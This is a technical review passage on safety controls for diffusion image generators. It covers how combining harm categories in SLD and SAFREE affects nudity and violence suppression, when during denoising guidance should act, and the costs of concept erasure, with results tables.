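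Harms can have a low ratio without conflicting. Seven perpendicular directions of equal length would each have a ratio of 0.38 because the pooled direction combines all seven. The ratio also doesn't measure how much shorter the pooled direction has become, since the formula divides by its length. In the example with equal lengths, the average moves the image only 0.2 along the direction away from sexual content, less than half of what one might expect from a ratio of 0.45.

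On sexual prompts, Xiang and colleagues found that the ratio for sexual content was notably low and that the ratios fluctuated from step to step. They published the ratios only as heat maps, so readers can't tell whether the ratio for sexual content was below the 0.38 expected from unrelated harms.

### Harmful rates with one category, two and all

The harmful rates are much stronger evidence. Xiang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SLD-Max on 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a collection made for video generators. They used NudeNet to classify the images from the sexual prompts and Q16 for those from the violent prompts, so rates in different columns aren't comparable.

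| Harms that SLD steers away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no control) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Hate and sexual content can serve as controls A and B in the four-rate comparison. On sexual prompts, their combination meets the definition of destructive interference because 5.8% of images (29) are harmful, compared with 3.2% (16) when the sexual content control is used alone. A gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the runs were independent. Pooling all seven categories is clearly worse than using the sexual content control alone, with 244 harmful images instead of 16.

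On violent prompts, the same pair is complementary. Its rate is 20.4%, compared with 26.4% and 34.6% for its parts. If the parts acted independently, the expected rate would be 34.6 × 26.4 / 52.8, or 17.3%, but with 500 prompts, chance could account for the difference. The pair's effect therefore depends on what the prompt asks for. When one part of the list names the actual harm, the other can only interfere with it, but when neither does, each helps a little and a longer list may cover more cases.

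Xiang and colleagues attribute the losses to the directions partly canceling when they are averaged. Averaging is a useful comparison, but SLD doesn't average anything here. The text encoder processes the joined list as one text, and the network responds to that text as a whole. The sexual keywords could lose influence because they are a small part of a long list, even if no direction opposes them.

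The low rates under SLD-Max may also partly reflect images that the control has ruined. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports that binary classifiers such as NudeNet and Q16 often classify meaningless noise as safe. Such errors could make the matching category look better than it is, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 3.2% versus 48.8%.

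### Other keywords, SAFREE and a newer generator

Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with two other keyword lists, with SAFREE in place of SLD, and on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different network architecture. One of the new lists consists of just the seven category names. The other has 42 detailed keywords, six for each category. These are the harmful rates on sexual prompts:

| Setting | No control | Hate | Sexual content | Both | All seven |
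|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, category names | 67.2% | 72.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 42.9% |
| SLD, detailed keywords | 67.2% | 67.4% | 2.8% | 28.2% | 25.8% |
| SAFREE | 67.2% | 72.6% | 32.6% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| SLD on Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 18.2% |

Steering away from both hate and sexual content works less well than steering away from sexual content alone in every setting, so this finding is robust. The evidence that steering away from hate increases nudity is weak. Doing so makes practically no difference on Stable Diffusion 3 or with detailed keywords. In the other tests, it raises the rate by about five points, or some 26 images, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Those tests also share one baseline run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so if that run happened to produce few harmful images, steering away from hate would look harmful in all of them.

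The results with detailed keywords are also inconsistent with a simple version of the dilution argument. Half of the pair's keywords are sexual, compared with one in seven of the full list's, yet the full list has a lower harmful rate (25.8% against 28.2%). The difference could be due to chance, but if the argument held, the five additional categories should have made the result clearly worse. Neither the number of categories nor the share of relevant keywords predicts how well a list works.

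Violent prompts give a more mixed picture:

| Setting | Hate | Sexual content | Both | Independence benchmark | Violence | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, category names | 34.6% | 34.8% | 23.8% | 22.8% | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| SLD, detailed keywords | 20.4% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| SAFREE | 41.0% | 34.6% | 31.0% | 26.9% | 22.0% | 26.6% |
| SLD on Stable Diffusion 3 | 30.4% | 33.0% | 30.2% | 20.2% | 22.8% | 24.0% |

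With category names, the pair is complementary and nearly reaches its benchmark. With SAFREE it is also complementary, but the margin could be due to chance. In the other two settings it is redundant. The detailed and original lists have identical rates for the pair and for all seven categories, which may be a copying error. Using only the matching category works best in every setting, but on Stable Diffusion 3 its advantage over the full list is only 1.2 points, or six images.

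Pooling generally does less damage on Stable Diffusion 3, the newer generator. On sexual prompts, naming all seven categories instead of only the right one makes results 10 points worse on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 46 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SLD's usual list. Stable Diffusion 3 has an additional, larger text encoder, which might better separate the items in a long list. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a single newer model isn't enough to show a trend.

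The SAFREE result needs a different explanation from cancellation, because a longer list of harms should enlarge the unsafe subspace and make the projection remove more. The loss probably comes from how SAFREE flags tokens, by comparing each one with the others. When the subspace covers seven harms, more tokens may lie near it, and a sexual token may no longer stand out.

With the full list, SAFREE lowers the harmful rate on nudity only slightly, from 67.2% with no control to 63.0%. Comparisons between controls, or between a stack of controls and its parts, are fair only if every control has a list that suits the harm being tested.

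### Opposed or merely unrelated

In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) examined the same seven categories in the text encoder, before any image is generated. For each category, they computed the subspace that best captures the embeddings of 30 unsafe terms. They measured the overlap between these subspaces using principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. For comparison, they did the same with unrelated harmless categories and with groups of dog breeds, which are clearly related. The unsafe categories overlapped about as little as the unrelated harmless ones.

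They also left out one category at a time and built a shared subspace from the remaining six. This subspace captured much less of the omitted category than of the other six, and a difference remained even when they enlarged it. There seems to be no general "unsafe" direction that a control could learn from some harms and apply to others.

This supports the view that harms need separate directions, but doesn't show that any of those directions are opposed. A subspace has no sign, so principal angles can't distinguish two directions that agree from two that are opposed. If the directions are roughly perpendicular, steering away from hate should not affect nudity, which fits most of the harmful rates above. An average of seven perpendicular directions also keeps only a seventh of each, so pooling can fail badly even if no directions are opposed. However, Park, Lee and Shim measured text embeddings,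 while SLD works with noise predictions, where the network could relate the harms differently.

### Steering away from one category at a time

The remedy that Xiang and colleagues propose is to apply only the most relevant category. They call it *Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance*, or CASG. With SLD, it first computes how each category $i$ and the prompt shift the network's unprompted prediction:

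$$g_i = \epsilon(z_t, c_i) - \epsilon(z_t), \qquad g_p = \epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)$$

Here $c_i$ is the embedding of the category's keywords. CASG then chooses the category whose shift is best aligned with the prompt's:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_i \frac{g_i \cdot g_p}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

SLD runs as usual, but with the keywords of $h^{*}$ instead of the full list. CASG chooses the category again at every denoising step, so it can correct for nudity at one step and violence at the next. When the category changes, SLD's momentum carries over some of the correction for the previous one.

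With SAFREE, CASG chooses the category whose subspace contains the largest part of the prompt's embedding $p$. This is the category with the smallest $\|(I-P_i)\,p\|$, where $P_i$ projects onto the category's subspace. The choice stays the same throughout generation because $p$ doesn't change. It may also be biased toward categories with more keywords, because a larger subspace leaves less of any prompt outside it.

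Xiang and colleagues tested CASG on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four prompt collections and counted an image as harmful if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. They also tried a simpler alternative in which a language model picks a category from the prompt and SLD uses that category throughout.

| Controls | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% |
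| SAFREE | 20.0% | 41.5% | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 11.8% |
| SLD | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% |
| SLD, GPT-4o picks the category | 11.6% | 12.3% | 20.1% | – |
| SLD, QwenGuard picks the category | 14.0% | 21.1% | 23.3% | – |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% |

CASG lowers the harmful rate in all eight comparisons with the original controls, and helps SLD most. On I2P, it reduces the harmful rate relative to SLD alone by 61% for sexual content but only 1% for harassment. Quality on harmless captions is practically unchanged, with a CLIP score of 29.4 against 29.2 for SLD alone.

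Choosing the right category once can provide much of the benefit. On T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4o's choice achieves 84% of CASG's improvement over SLD. On Unsafe Diffusion, a set of 904 user prompts, both language models make SLD worse. The researchers attribute this to misclassified prompts and to the fixed category. Unsafe Diffusion also includes political content, which fits none of the seven categories, so a classifier has to misclassify those prompts. GPT-4o is well behind current language models, and a better classifier might close some of the gap. One could test whether changing the category during generation matters by having CASG choose at an early step and keep that choice.

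Rewording the list can also achieve much of the gain. With SLD's original keywords, CASG lowered the harmful rate on T2VSafetyBench from 25.2% to 9.8%. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the keywords with synonyms, ordinary SLD's rate fell to 14.8%, about two thirds of that improvement, and adding CASG lowered it only to 10.6%. Much of CASG's gain with the original keywords is therefore due to their poor wording.

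CASG's main drawback is that it can slow image generation. SLD alone needs three noise predictions per step, but adding CASG with seven categories raises this to nine. The time per image rises from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor. With SAFREE, CASG adds less than a tenth of a second because it only has to compare embeddings.

Another experiment with separate directions supports choosing a single category. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) transfers safety directions from language models to visual generators. An idealised version that is always given the correct category typically reduced harmful output the most, while weighting all categories equally had a more moderate effect. Similarity to the prompt was about the same for both. The idealised result is an upper limit, because a real control has to predict the category.

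### Handling several harms at once

A picture can be both violent and sexual, but CASG can address only one of these harms at each step. Xiang and colleagues report no separate results for prompts that combine harms. Two other methods keep several categories active without averaging them.

Kil and colleagues assign each position in the latent to a single type of harm. Their method first checks whether the prompt's direction is sufficiently aligned with a broad harm such as sexual content. If it is, the method uses attention maps to locate narrower types, such as "naked body" or "sexual acts", and picks the strongest match at each position. It then steers that position away from the matched type and towards a safe alternative, such as a clothed person. A weapon in one corner and a naked figure in another can receive different corrections in the same step, if the attention maps separate them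 correctly.

*Keep It CALM* instead turns each relevant category into a condition that the text embedding has to meet. Let $q_c$ be the unit vector that points from harmless to unsafe terms in category $c$. The method, CALM, replaces a token's vector $h$ with the closest vector $z$ for which

$$q_c \cdot z \le -m$$

holds for every relevant category, where $m$ is a small safety margin. Take the two directions from the earlier example, $q_1 = (1, 0)$ and $q_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, a token at $(0, 0)$ and a margin of 0.1. Meeting either condition alone takes a move of length 0.1. Averaging those two moves gives $(-0.02, -0.04)$, which meets neither. The closest point that meets both is $(-0.1, -0.2)$, a move of length 0.22. Even directions that are 127° apart needn't interfere, then, if the control treats them as joint conditions, but the edit to the prompt is more than twice as long.

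The same reasoning might apply to two separate controls, such as one against nudity and one against violence. Pooling their keywords would risk the losses that Xiang and colleagues found. The study of pooled lists doesn't show what would happen if the controls' corrections were instead added at full strength.

### What stronger suppression costs

Adding a second control usually changes the image more, including things the user legitimately wanted. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that part of this damage is unavoidable when a generator's representations of wanted and unwanted concepts overlap, which they call *concept entanglement*.

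The region for a concept such as "dog" consists of the network's cross-attention activations, recorded halfway through generation, for all prompts that produce a dog. The overlap coefficient $\kappa$ is the fraction of this region that other concepts also occupy. It is estimated from 50 prompts per concept by counting how many of the target concept's activations lie close to those of a related concept. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, $\kappa$ is 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles.

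Their main result is a lower bound on the damage:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average shift in activations on prompts for other concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target. $L$ limits how quickly that probability can change as the activations shift. Reducing the probability from 1 to $\varepsilon$ requires a shift of at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$ throughout the target's region. If a fraction $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts fall in the same region, their activations shift too. With the researchers' estimate of 0.174 for $L$ and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the target's activations must shift by at least 5.5. The average shift for other concepts is then at least 4.9 for dogs and 1.5 for castles.

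The second step is doubtful because $\kappa$ measures how much of the dog region other concepts occupy, not the share of other prompts that fall inside it. The tests use 65 concepts, and the method finds five close neighbours of "dog". Even if every prompt for these five fell into the overlap, they would make up only 8% of prompts spread evenly over the other 64 concepts, far below 89%. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the two measures correspond. This assumption is more plausible for an average over close neighbours than for an average over everything else the generator can draw.

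Another problem is that some of the measured damage to neighbouring concepts is successful suppression. The neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, and a generator that has lost the concept of a dog should fail to draw a beagle.

In the experiments, thirteen methods suppressed five everyday concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. None of them, on average, both stopped more than 90% of direct requests for the target and kept more than 80% of the generator's ability to draw its neighbours. SLD-Max and SAFREE were among the methods, each on its own:

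| Control | Direct requests that still produce the target | Indirect prompts that produce it | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 0.4% | 0.5% | 59% | 89% |
| SAFREE | 8.6% | 8.4% | 65% | 86% |

An indirect prompt describes a typical context for the target without naming it (for "horse", a jockey at a racetrack). SLD alone suppresses the concepts almost completely, so adding SAFREE could hardly improve suppression on these prompts but might damage the neighbours further.

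If the bound holds, the minimum damage from adding a second control depends on how much suppression it adds. Suppose the first control leaves an $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 and the second reduces it to 0.1. The factor $1-\varepsilon$ rises from 0.4 to 0.9, so the minimum damage more than doubles. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the minimum by about 6%. These figures are lower limits on the damage, and a redundant control can shift many activations without making the output any safer.

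Wang and colleagues didn't test harmful concepts, so it is unclear whether nudity or violence behaves more like "dog" or like "castle". *Keep It CALM* offers some evidence from the text encoder. A simple classifier that separates unsafe from ordinary harmless terms wrongly flags 3.4% of other ordinary terms, but 27% of harmless terms from areas such as combat sports, historical conflict and medical emergencies. Park, Lee and Shim also found that removing a larger shared subspace of unsafe terms distorted the terms from these areas more, and eventually began to distort ordinary ones too.

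## Experiments on timing: which control should act at which step

A safety correction can come too early or too late. In the first denoising steps, the latent is almost pure noise, and the network settles the layout, including where a figure stands, how large it is and which colours dominate. Later steps add texture and detail. Guidance away from nudity may have little to correct before a body begins to form, and it can change only details once the outline has settled. When controls are combined, timing also determines whether two of them act on the same steps, and so whether their corrections can add up, cancel or overshoot.

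SLD's recommended settings include an early example of a schedule, a warm-up that shortens from 15 steps at the Weak setting to none at Max. The rate of harmful output also falls from Weak to Max, but Schramowski and colleagues changed other parameters along with the warm-up, so we can't tell how much the earlier start contributed.

SLD's momentum also makes its correction start abruptly, because the momentum accumulates during the warm-up steps, before any correction is applied. If the raw correction were the same size at every step, the first correction applied would be 1.43 times that size with the Medium setting and 1.68 times with Strong.

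### Negative prompts take effect late

*Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) examines when a negative prompt starts to work. Ban, Wang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and recorded the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. In a picture of a woman, the attention for "glasses" settled on her head within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but only by the eighth step when it was the negative prompt.

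The delay follows from how guidance works. The network makes a separate prediction for each prompt from the same latent, and the sampler combines the two only afterwards. The prediction for the negative prompt therefore isn't based on the words of the ordinary prompt, so the negative prompt can't target the woman's face until the face appears in the latent.

To measure the delay, Ban and colleagues divided the attention strength of the negative word by that of the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt, and averaged the ratio over ten pairs of prompts and ten random seeds. For nouns, the ratio peaked at step 5. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off around step 10, when the object they described had formed.

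They propose that a negative prompt then removes the object by cancellation, because both predictions contain the object in the same place and one is subtracted from the other. In a successful removal of a potted plant, the negative prompt's attention reached the plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed removal, it reached the plant only at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete. These are individual pictures, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it.

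A negative prompt can produce the object it names, an effect called *reverse activation*. In one example, the ordinary prompt gave a picture without glasses, but adding "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps gave a picture with glasses.

The proposed explanation is that subtracting an object's pattern from an empty background leaves a faint pattern of the same shape, which the network starts to turn into the object. The negative prompt suppresses the object while it is active, but if it stops after a few steps, the object can develop. In a test with five pairs of prompts, the negative prompt did make the ordinary prediction contain more of the unwanted object.

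The explanation also depends on the network continuing in the direction it started. As evidence, Ban and colleagues cite the similarity between successive noise predictions, which reaches 99.5% in the first 25 steps. But most of the noise in the latent stays the same from one step to the next, so the predictions would be similar anyway.

Reverse activation matters for safety because a control that acts only in the first few steps could, in principle, produce the unsafe content it is meant to prevent. The risk should be greatest for harmless prompts, where there is no unsafe content to cancel. A test could measure this risk by counting the unsafe images that harmless prompts produce with and without a brief early negative prompt.

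### Does starting later remove more?

Ban and colleagues also varied the starting step and counted how many steps the negative prompt had to stay on to remove the object. In one example, it needed about ten steps when it started at step 1 and about four when it started at step 6. When it started after step 11, it did not work. They conclude that the middle steps are the most effective, and recommend using negative prompts from step 5 to step 15.

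But in both runs of this example, the object was gone by about step 9 or 10, so the first five steps of guidance seem to have been useless, though they did not prevent the removal.

A larger experiment compared applying the negative prompt at every step with applying it only in the recommended window, steps 5 to 15. The researchers took 1,000 captions from each of six datasets and generated five pictures per caption. The vision-language model GPT-4V named an object in each picture, and the researchers generated the picture again with that object as the negative prompt. GPT-4V found the object gone in 63% of cases when the negative prompt was active at every step and in 54% when it was active only in the window. (The paper's caption swaps these two rates, but the paper's definition of their ratio, given as 85%, fits only the order used here.) Human judges put the rates at 80% for every step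 and 65% for the window.

The window's advantage is that it changes the rest of the picture less. GPT-4V judged its result closer to the original in 83% of comparisons, and people did in 88%.

Negative prompts worked best when they were on throughout, so the delay doesn't mean that early guidance is counterproductive on average. Since Ban and colleagues found that starting after step 11 had no effect, the extra removals probably came from the first four steps. Their window suits someone who wants to delete an object, such as a lamp, and keep the rest of the image. A safety designer may accept changes to the rest of the image if the harmful content is more likely to be removed.

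### The case for acting early

Kim and colleagues recommend the opposite for Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), the control that pushes the latent away from a set of unsafe reference images. They argue that guidance should be strong at the beginning and then fade to zero. They base this on the theory of *control barrier functions*, which engineers use to keep robots out of forbidden areas.

The argument treats generation as a continuous movement of the latent $x$ from noise at time $s=0$ to a picture at $s=1$:

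$$\frac{dx}{ds} = f(s,x) + \beta(s)\,\nabla E(x)$$

Here $f$ is the movement that the generator would make by itself, $E$ grows with the distance from the unsafe references, and $\beta$ is the strength of the guidance. A barrier function $h(x)$ is positive for safe latents, negative for unsafe ones and zero on the border between them. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{ds} = \nabla h\cdot f + \beta\,\nabla h\cdot\nabla E$$

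Kim and colleagues make two assumptions about latents near the border. The guidance must point toward safety, so that $\nabla h\cdot\nabla E$ is at least some positive number $\mu$. The generator's own movement must be weak there, so that $\nabla h\cdot f$ is no larger in size than $L(s)\,|h|$, where $L$ is a non-negative function of time. From these assumptions they derive a lower limit on safety at a deadline $s_c$:

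$$h(s_c) \;\ge\; e^{\int_0^{s_c} L(\tau)\,d\tau}\,h(0) \;+\; \mu\int_0^{s_c} e^{\int_u^{s_c} L(\tau)\,d\tau}\,\beta(u)\,du$$

The exponential in the second integral is the weight of a push made at time $u$. It is largest at the start and falls to 1 at the deadline. If $L$ is 2 throughout and the deadline is at 0.5, a push at the start counts $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as much as one at the deadline. Intuitively, the generator may carry an unsafe latent further from the border over time, so correcting it early requires less force.

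However, the derivation holds only while the latent is on the unsafe side. There $h$ is negative, and in the worst case the generator changes it at the rate $Lh$, making it more negative. On the safe side, the worst-case rate is $-Lh$, because the generator may pull the latent back toward the border. The weight then becomes $e^{-\int_u^{s_c} L}$, which *increases* with time because an early push has longer to wear off. A latent that starts on the unsafe side must cross the border to be safe by the deadline, so it passes through both cases, and the theorem doesn't show that earlier is better in general.

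The second half of the recommendation, fading the guidance to zero, has even less support from the theory. Kim and colleagues assume that after the deadline the generator keeps every safe latent safe without guidance. They consider this reasonable because late steps change only fine details, but it amounts to assuming that late guidance is unnecessary. The theorem doesn't give a value for the deadline, so the length of the window has to come from experiments.

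### What the window experiments measured

Kim and colleagues tested different windows with SGF on top of SAFREE, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, 50 steps and the three collections of adversarial nudity prompts on which they had also tested the full stack. They varied the window in three ways:

- They kept the strength at each step constant and extended the window from the first 20% of the generation to the first 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%.
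- They extended the window in the same way but lowered the strength, so that the total amount of guidance stayed the same.
- They moved a window of about 20% from the beginning of the generation to later positions.

In all three tests, the attack success rate was lowest when SGF acted in the first 20% or 40% of the steps. The rate rose when the window was longer or later, and in some pictures nudity reappeared as the window grew. Safe Denoiser showed the same pattern, with one exception on Ring-A-Bell. The paper presents these results only as charts.

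The extended windows may have done worse because the guidance was too strong. For its main results, SGF used a strength of 0.0015 over the first 40% of the generation. The tests with constant strength used 0.03, twenty times as much. Even when the total strength was held constant, the longest window used about 0.006, roughly four times the main setting. Guidance that strong could distort the latent over 47 steps, so these tests don't show that late guidance at normal strength is harmful.

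The experiment also can't distinguish a benefit of SGF acting early from a benefit of SGF acting together with SAFREE. SAFREE's prompt edit lasts for about the first five to nine steps, so an SGF window covering the first ten steps coincides with it almost exactly. Moving SGF to steps 11 to 20 makes it act later, but also separates it from SAFREE.

In one test in the same paper, Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a small set of photographs until it reproduced them, then used SGF alone to push it away from those photographs. They measured how closely the generated pictures matched the training set, using the 95th percentile of similarity.

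| SGF active in | Similarity to training pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0.437 | 41.2 |
| First 20% | 0.338 | 32.4 |
| First 40% | 0.328 | 35.7 |
| First 60% | 0.334 | 37.0 |
| First 80% | 0.324 | 40.4 |
| First 95% | 0.317 | 43.1 |

(The main text gives 0.328 for the first 20%.) Guidance during the first fifth of the generation achieves most of the reduction in copying, which supports an early start. Guidance through almost the whole generation reduces copying slightly more but lowers image quality, the same trade-off that Ban and colleagues found with negative prompts.

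### Can both recommendations be right?

The "early" and "delayed" windows overlap more than their names suggest. Steps 5 to 15 of 30 cover about 13% to 50% of the generation, and SGF's main setting covers 0 to 40%. If both samplers space their steps evenly, the windows share more than a quarter of the generation, including the steps in which Ban and colleagues' example object disappeared. The main difference is the first 13%, which only SGF's setting covers.

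The difference in method could explain that disagreement. A negative prompt can cancel an unwanted object only after the object has begun to form in the latent, which hasn't happened in the first steps. SGF compares the whole predicted picture with reference images and doesn't need to locate an object. Even a blurred prediction may resemble a blurred average of nude photographs. SGF's push also depends on this comparison, whereas a constant negative prompt acts with the same weight whether or not the object is forming.

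But a text condition can be effective when it is on from the first step. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a constant negative prompt against nudity at all 50 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompt reduced the attack success rate on one version of Ring-A-Bell from 93% to 21%. The test doesn't show how much the first steps contributed to this reduction, only that a large reduction is possible when they are included. This result and the higher removal rate that Ban and colleagues measured for guidance at every step make it unlikely that the difference in method explains the whole disagreement.

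The two teams also had different goals. Ban and colleagues chose their window to preserve the background, while Kim and colleagues judged their nudity tests by the attack success rate. Their targets differed too, since glasses are a small detail that depends on where the face is, whereas a naked body can determine the composition of the whole picture. Adversarial nudity prompts push toward nudity from the start, so an early negative prompt has something to cancel, but reverse activation was found where the ordinary prompt did not produce the object at all.

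One could separate these explanations by running a negative prompt and SGF separately on the same generator, with the same prompts and sequence of shifted windows. If the negative prompt worked best later than SGF, the method would affect the best timing. If both worked best early for nudity and later for small objects, the best timing would be affected by what is being suppressed.

### Letting the picture set the schedule

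A designer doesn't have to choose a window in advance. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* instead sets the strength of a negative prompt according to the probability $p$ that the unwanted content is forming:

$$\lambda = \lambda_0\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\lambda_0 = 1$, the strength is 0.01 at a probability of 1%, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. With $\lambda_0 = 1$ and an exact value of $p$, this guidance would produce the generator's normal output minus the unwanted content. A constant negative prompt lacks this property, and in a one-dimensional test it missed the correct distribution completely.

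The control, Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG), estimates $p$ as it goes along. It starts from a low prior probability. After each step it compares the new latent $x$ with two predictions made beforehand, one for the unwanted content, $\mu_-$, and one without that condition, $\mu$:

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\|x-\mu\|^2 - \|x-\mu_-\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise added in that step. If the latent has landed closer to $\mu_-$, the probability rises. In practice the method damps these changes, adds a small bias toward raising the probability, and keeps $p$ within fixed limits. The guidance is weak at first because nothing can yet be recognised in the noise, so DNG behaves more like Ban and colleagues' delayed window than like SGF's early one.

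The DNG experiments are small. On CIFAR-10, DNG removed one of the ten classes of photographs with less damage to the others than constant negative prompting or SLD. On Stable Diffusion 2, the researchers used five prompts that imply an object without naming it, such as "English breakfast", with "egg" as the negative prompt. The guidance became active at different steps for different prompts. With an unrelated negative prompt, such as a view of a skyline, DNG switched off and left the picture nearly unchanged, while constant negative prompting altered it. The researchers didn't measure how often the egg disappeared.

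Choi and colleagues argue that $p$ is hard to estimate for text prompts, because "everything except nudity" is not a well-defined class. Their control, Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), uses a score instead. At each step it calculates

$$\|\epsilon(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon(z_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon(z_t,c_-)\|^2$$

where $c_-$ is the embedding of the unwanted concept. The difference is large when the prompt moves the prediction far from the unprompted one and close to the unwanted one. CRG adds this value, with a weight $k/2$, to a weighted average of the values from earlier steps to get the concept's presence $P$. If $P$ is below a threshold $\tau$, CRG does nothing. Otherwise it subtracts the unwanted direction $\Delta = \epsilon(z_t,c_-)-\epsilon(z_t)$ with the strength

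$$\omega = \frac{P-\tau}{k\,\|\Delta\|^2}$$

This is the smallest change to the noise prediction that brings the presence down to the threshold. With invented values of 5 for $P$, 2 for $\tau$, 3 for $k$ and 0.5 for $\|\Delta\|^2$, the strength is 2. If the presence falls to 3.5 at the next step, the strength halves. Choi and colleagues multiply $\omega$ by a factor above 1 because this made the control more robust.

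The table compares CRG with other controls on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 50 steps. It gives attack success rates for nudity, and FID relative to images generated without a control.

| Control | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 85.4% | 94.9% | – |
| SLD-Medium | 95.6% | 90.7% | 94.5% | 57.1 |
| Constant negative prompt | 21.1% | 33.8% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| DNG | 22.1% | 22.5% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
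| CRG | 1.1% | 2.6% | 16.4% | 36.1 |

DNG does no better than a constant negative prompt on Ring-A-Bell, so adapting the strength isn't enough by itself. CRG lets through slightly more attacks than DNG on MMA-Diffusion, but on the other two collections it does much better than every other control in the table, and it changes harmless pictures less. It can make strong corrections because it applies them only above the threshold. The results support basing the schedule on the picture, but they don't show at which steps CRG was active, so they don't settle whether early or later steps matter most.

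The warm-up delay can't be the main reason SLD-Medium failed completely, because SLD-Max has no warm-up and still let through 79% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts. SLD-Medium's failure is still consistent with a ten-step warm-up being too long for nudity.

In theory, a control that measures the picture, such as CRG, should work well as a second control. If the first control has already removed the harm, the measured presence falls and CRG does not interfere. But CRG's score depends on the model's prediction for the prompt, so an embedding edit could mask the signal, as it could with SLD. Choi and colleagues describe CRG as one layer of defence among several, but they compare it with SAFREE instead of running the two together.

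### Generators with very few steps

Schedules based on step counts fail when a generator takes only a few steps. In an eight-step generation, SLD would never act on its Weak or Medium setting and would act only once on Strong. SAFREE's edit would last for most or all of the generation.

When a generator takes only four evenly spaced steps, SGF's shortest window, the first 20% of the generation, contains only the first step, when the latent is still pure noise. Most controls also rely on many small corrections. With only four or eight steps, each correction has to be larger, which makes overshoot more likely. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) studied these problems on two newer generators, FLUX.1-lite with eight steps and a four-step generator that uses a technique called MeanFlow.

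Their own control, VESFlow, uses a classifier that estimates the probability $g$ that the predicted picture is unsafe. It changes the predicted velocity by

$$\Delta v = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g}{1-g}$$

where $t$ runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (picture) and a constant sets the overall strength. The sampler moves against the velocity, so adding this term moves the picture toward lower $g$. The first factor makes the correction strongest at the start. Because it would be infinite at $t=1$, Choi and Yoon cap it.

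These are the attack success rates for nudity:

| Control | FLUX, Ring-A-Bell | FLUX, MMA-Diffusion | MeanFlow, Ring-A-Bell | MeanFlow, MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 66.5% | 70.9% | 41.7% |
| SGF | 72.2% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| VESFlow | 26.6% | 5.2% | 15.2% | 7.5% |

SGF, which made SAFREE and SLD much safer on Stable Diffusion 1.4, has little effect here. On FLUX it seems to make Ring-A-Bell attacks more successful, but the difference is only six of 79 images and could easily be chance. Choi and Yoon tried SGF both in its original window and over the whole generation, and adjusted its strength, so the short window can't be the only reason it failed.

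They also tested VESFlow without guidance at the first step. The Ring-A-Bell rate rose from 27% to 58% on FLUX and from 6% to 27% on MeanFlow. They take this as support for SGF's claim that the earliest steps are critical. But the formula gives the first step far more weight than the others. With eight evenly spaced steps and the cap used for these figures, the factor is 50 at the first step and 6.5 at the second, and the first step accounts for almost 80% of the total. Leaving it out removes most of the guidance, so the test mainly shows that VESFlow works less well with much less guidance.

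The strong start may itself come from an approximation. VESFlow and DNG use the same expression, because $\frac{p}{1-p}\nabla\log p$ equals $\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}$, and yet DNG starts weak. At the beginning of a generation the latent contains almost no information about the final picture, so changing the latent slightly hardly changes the predicted picture. Choi and Yoon calculate how $g$ depends on the predicted picture and leave out how the predicted picture depends on the latent. In a simple case, where the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1, including this dependence replaces $t/(1-t)$ with

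$$\frac{t}{(1-t)^2+t^2}$$

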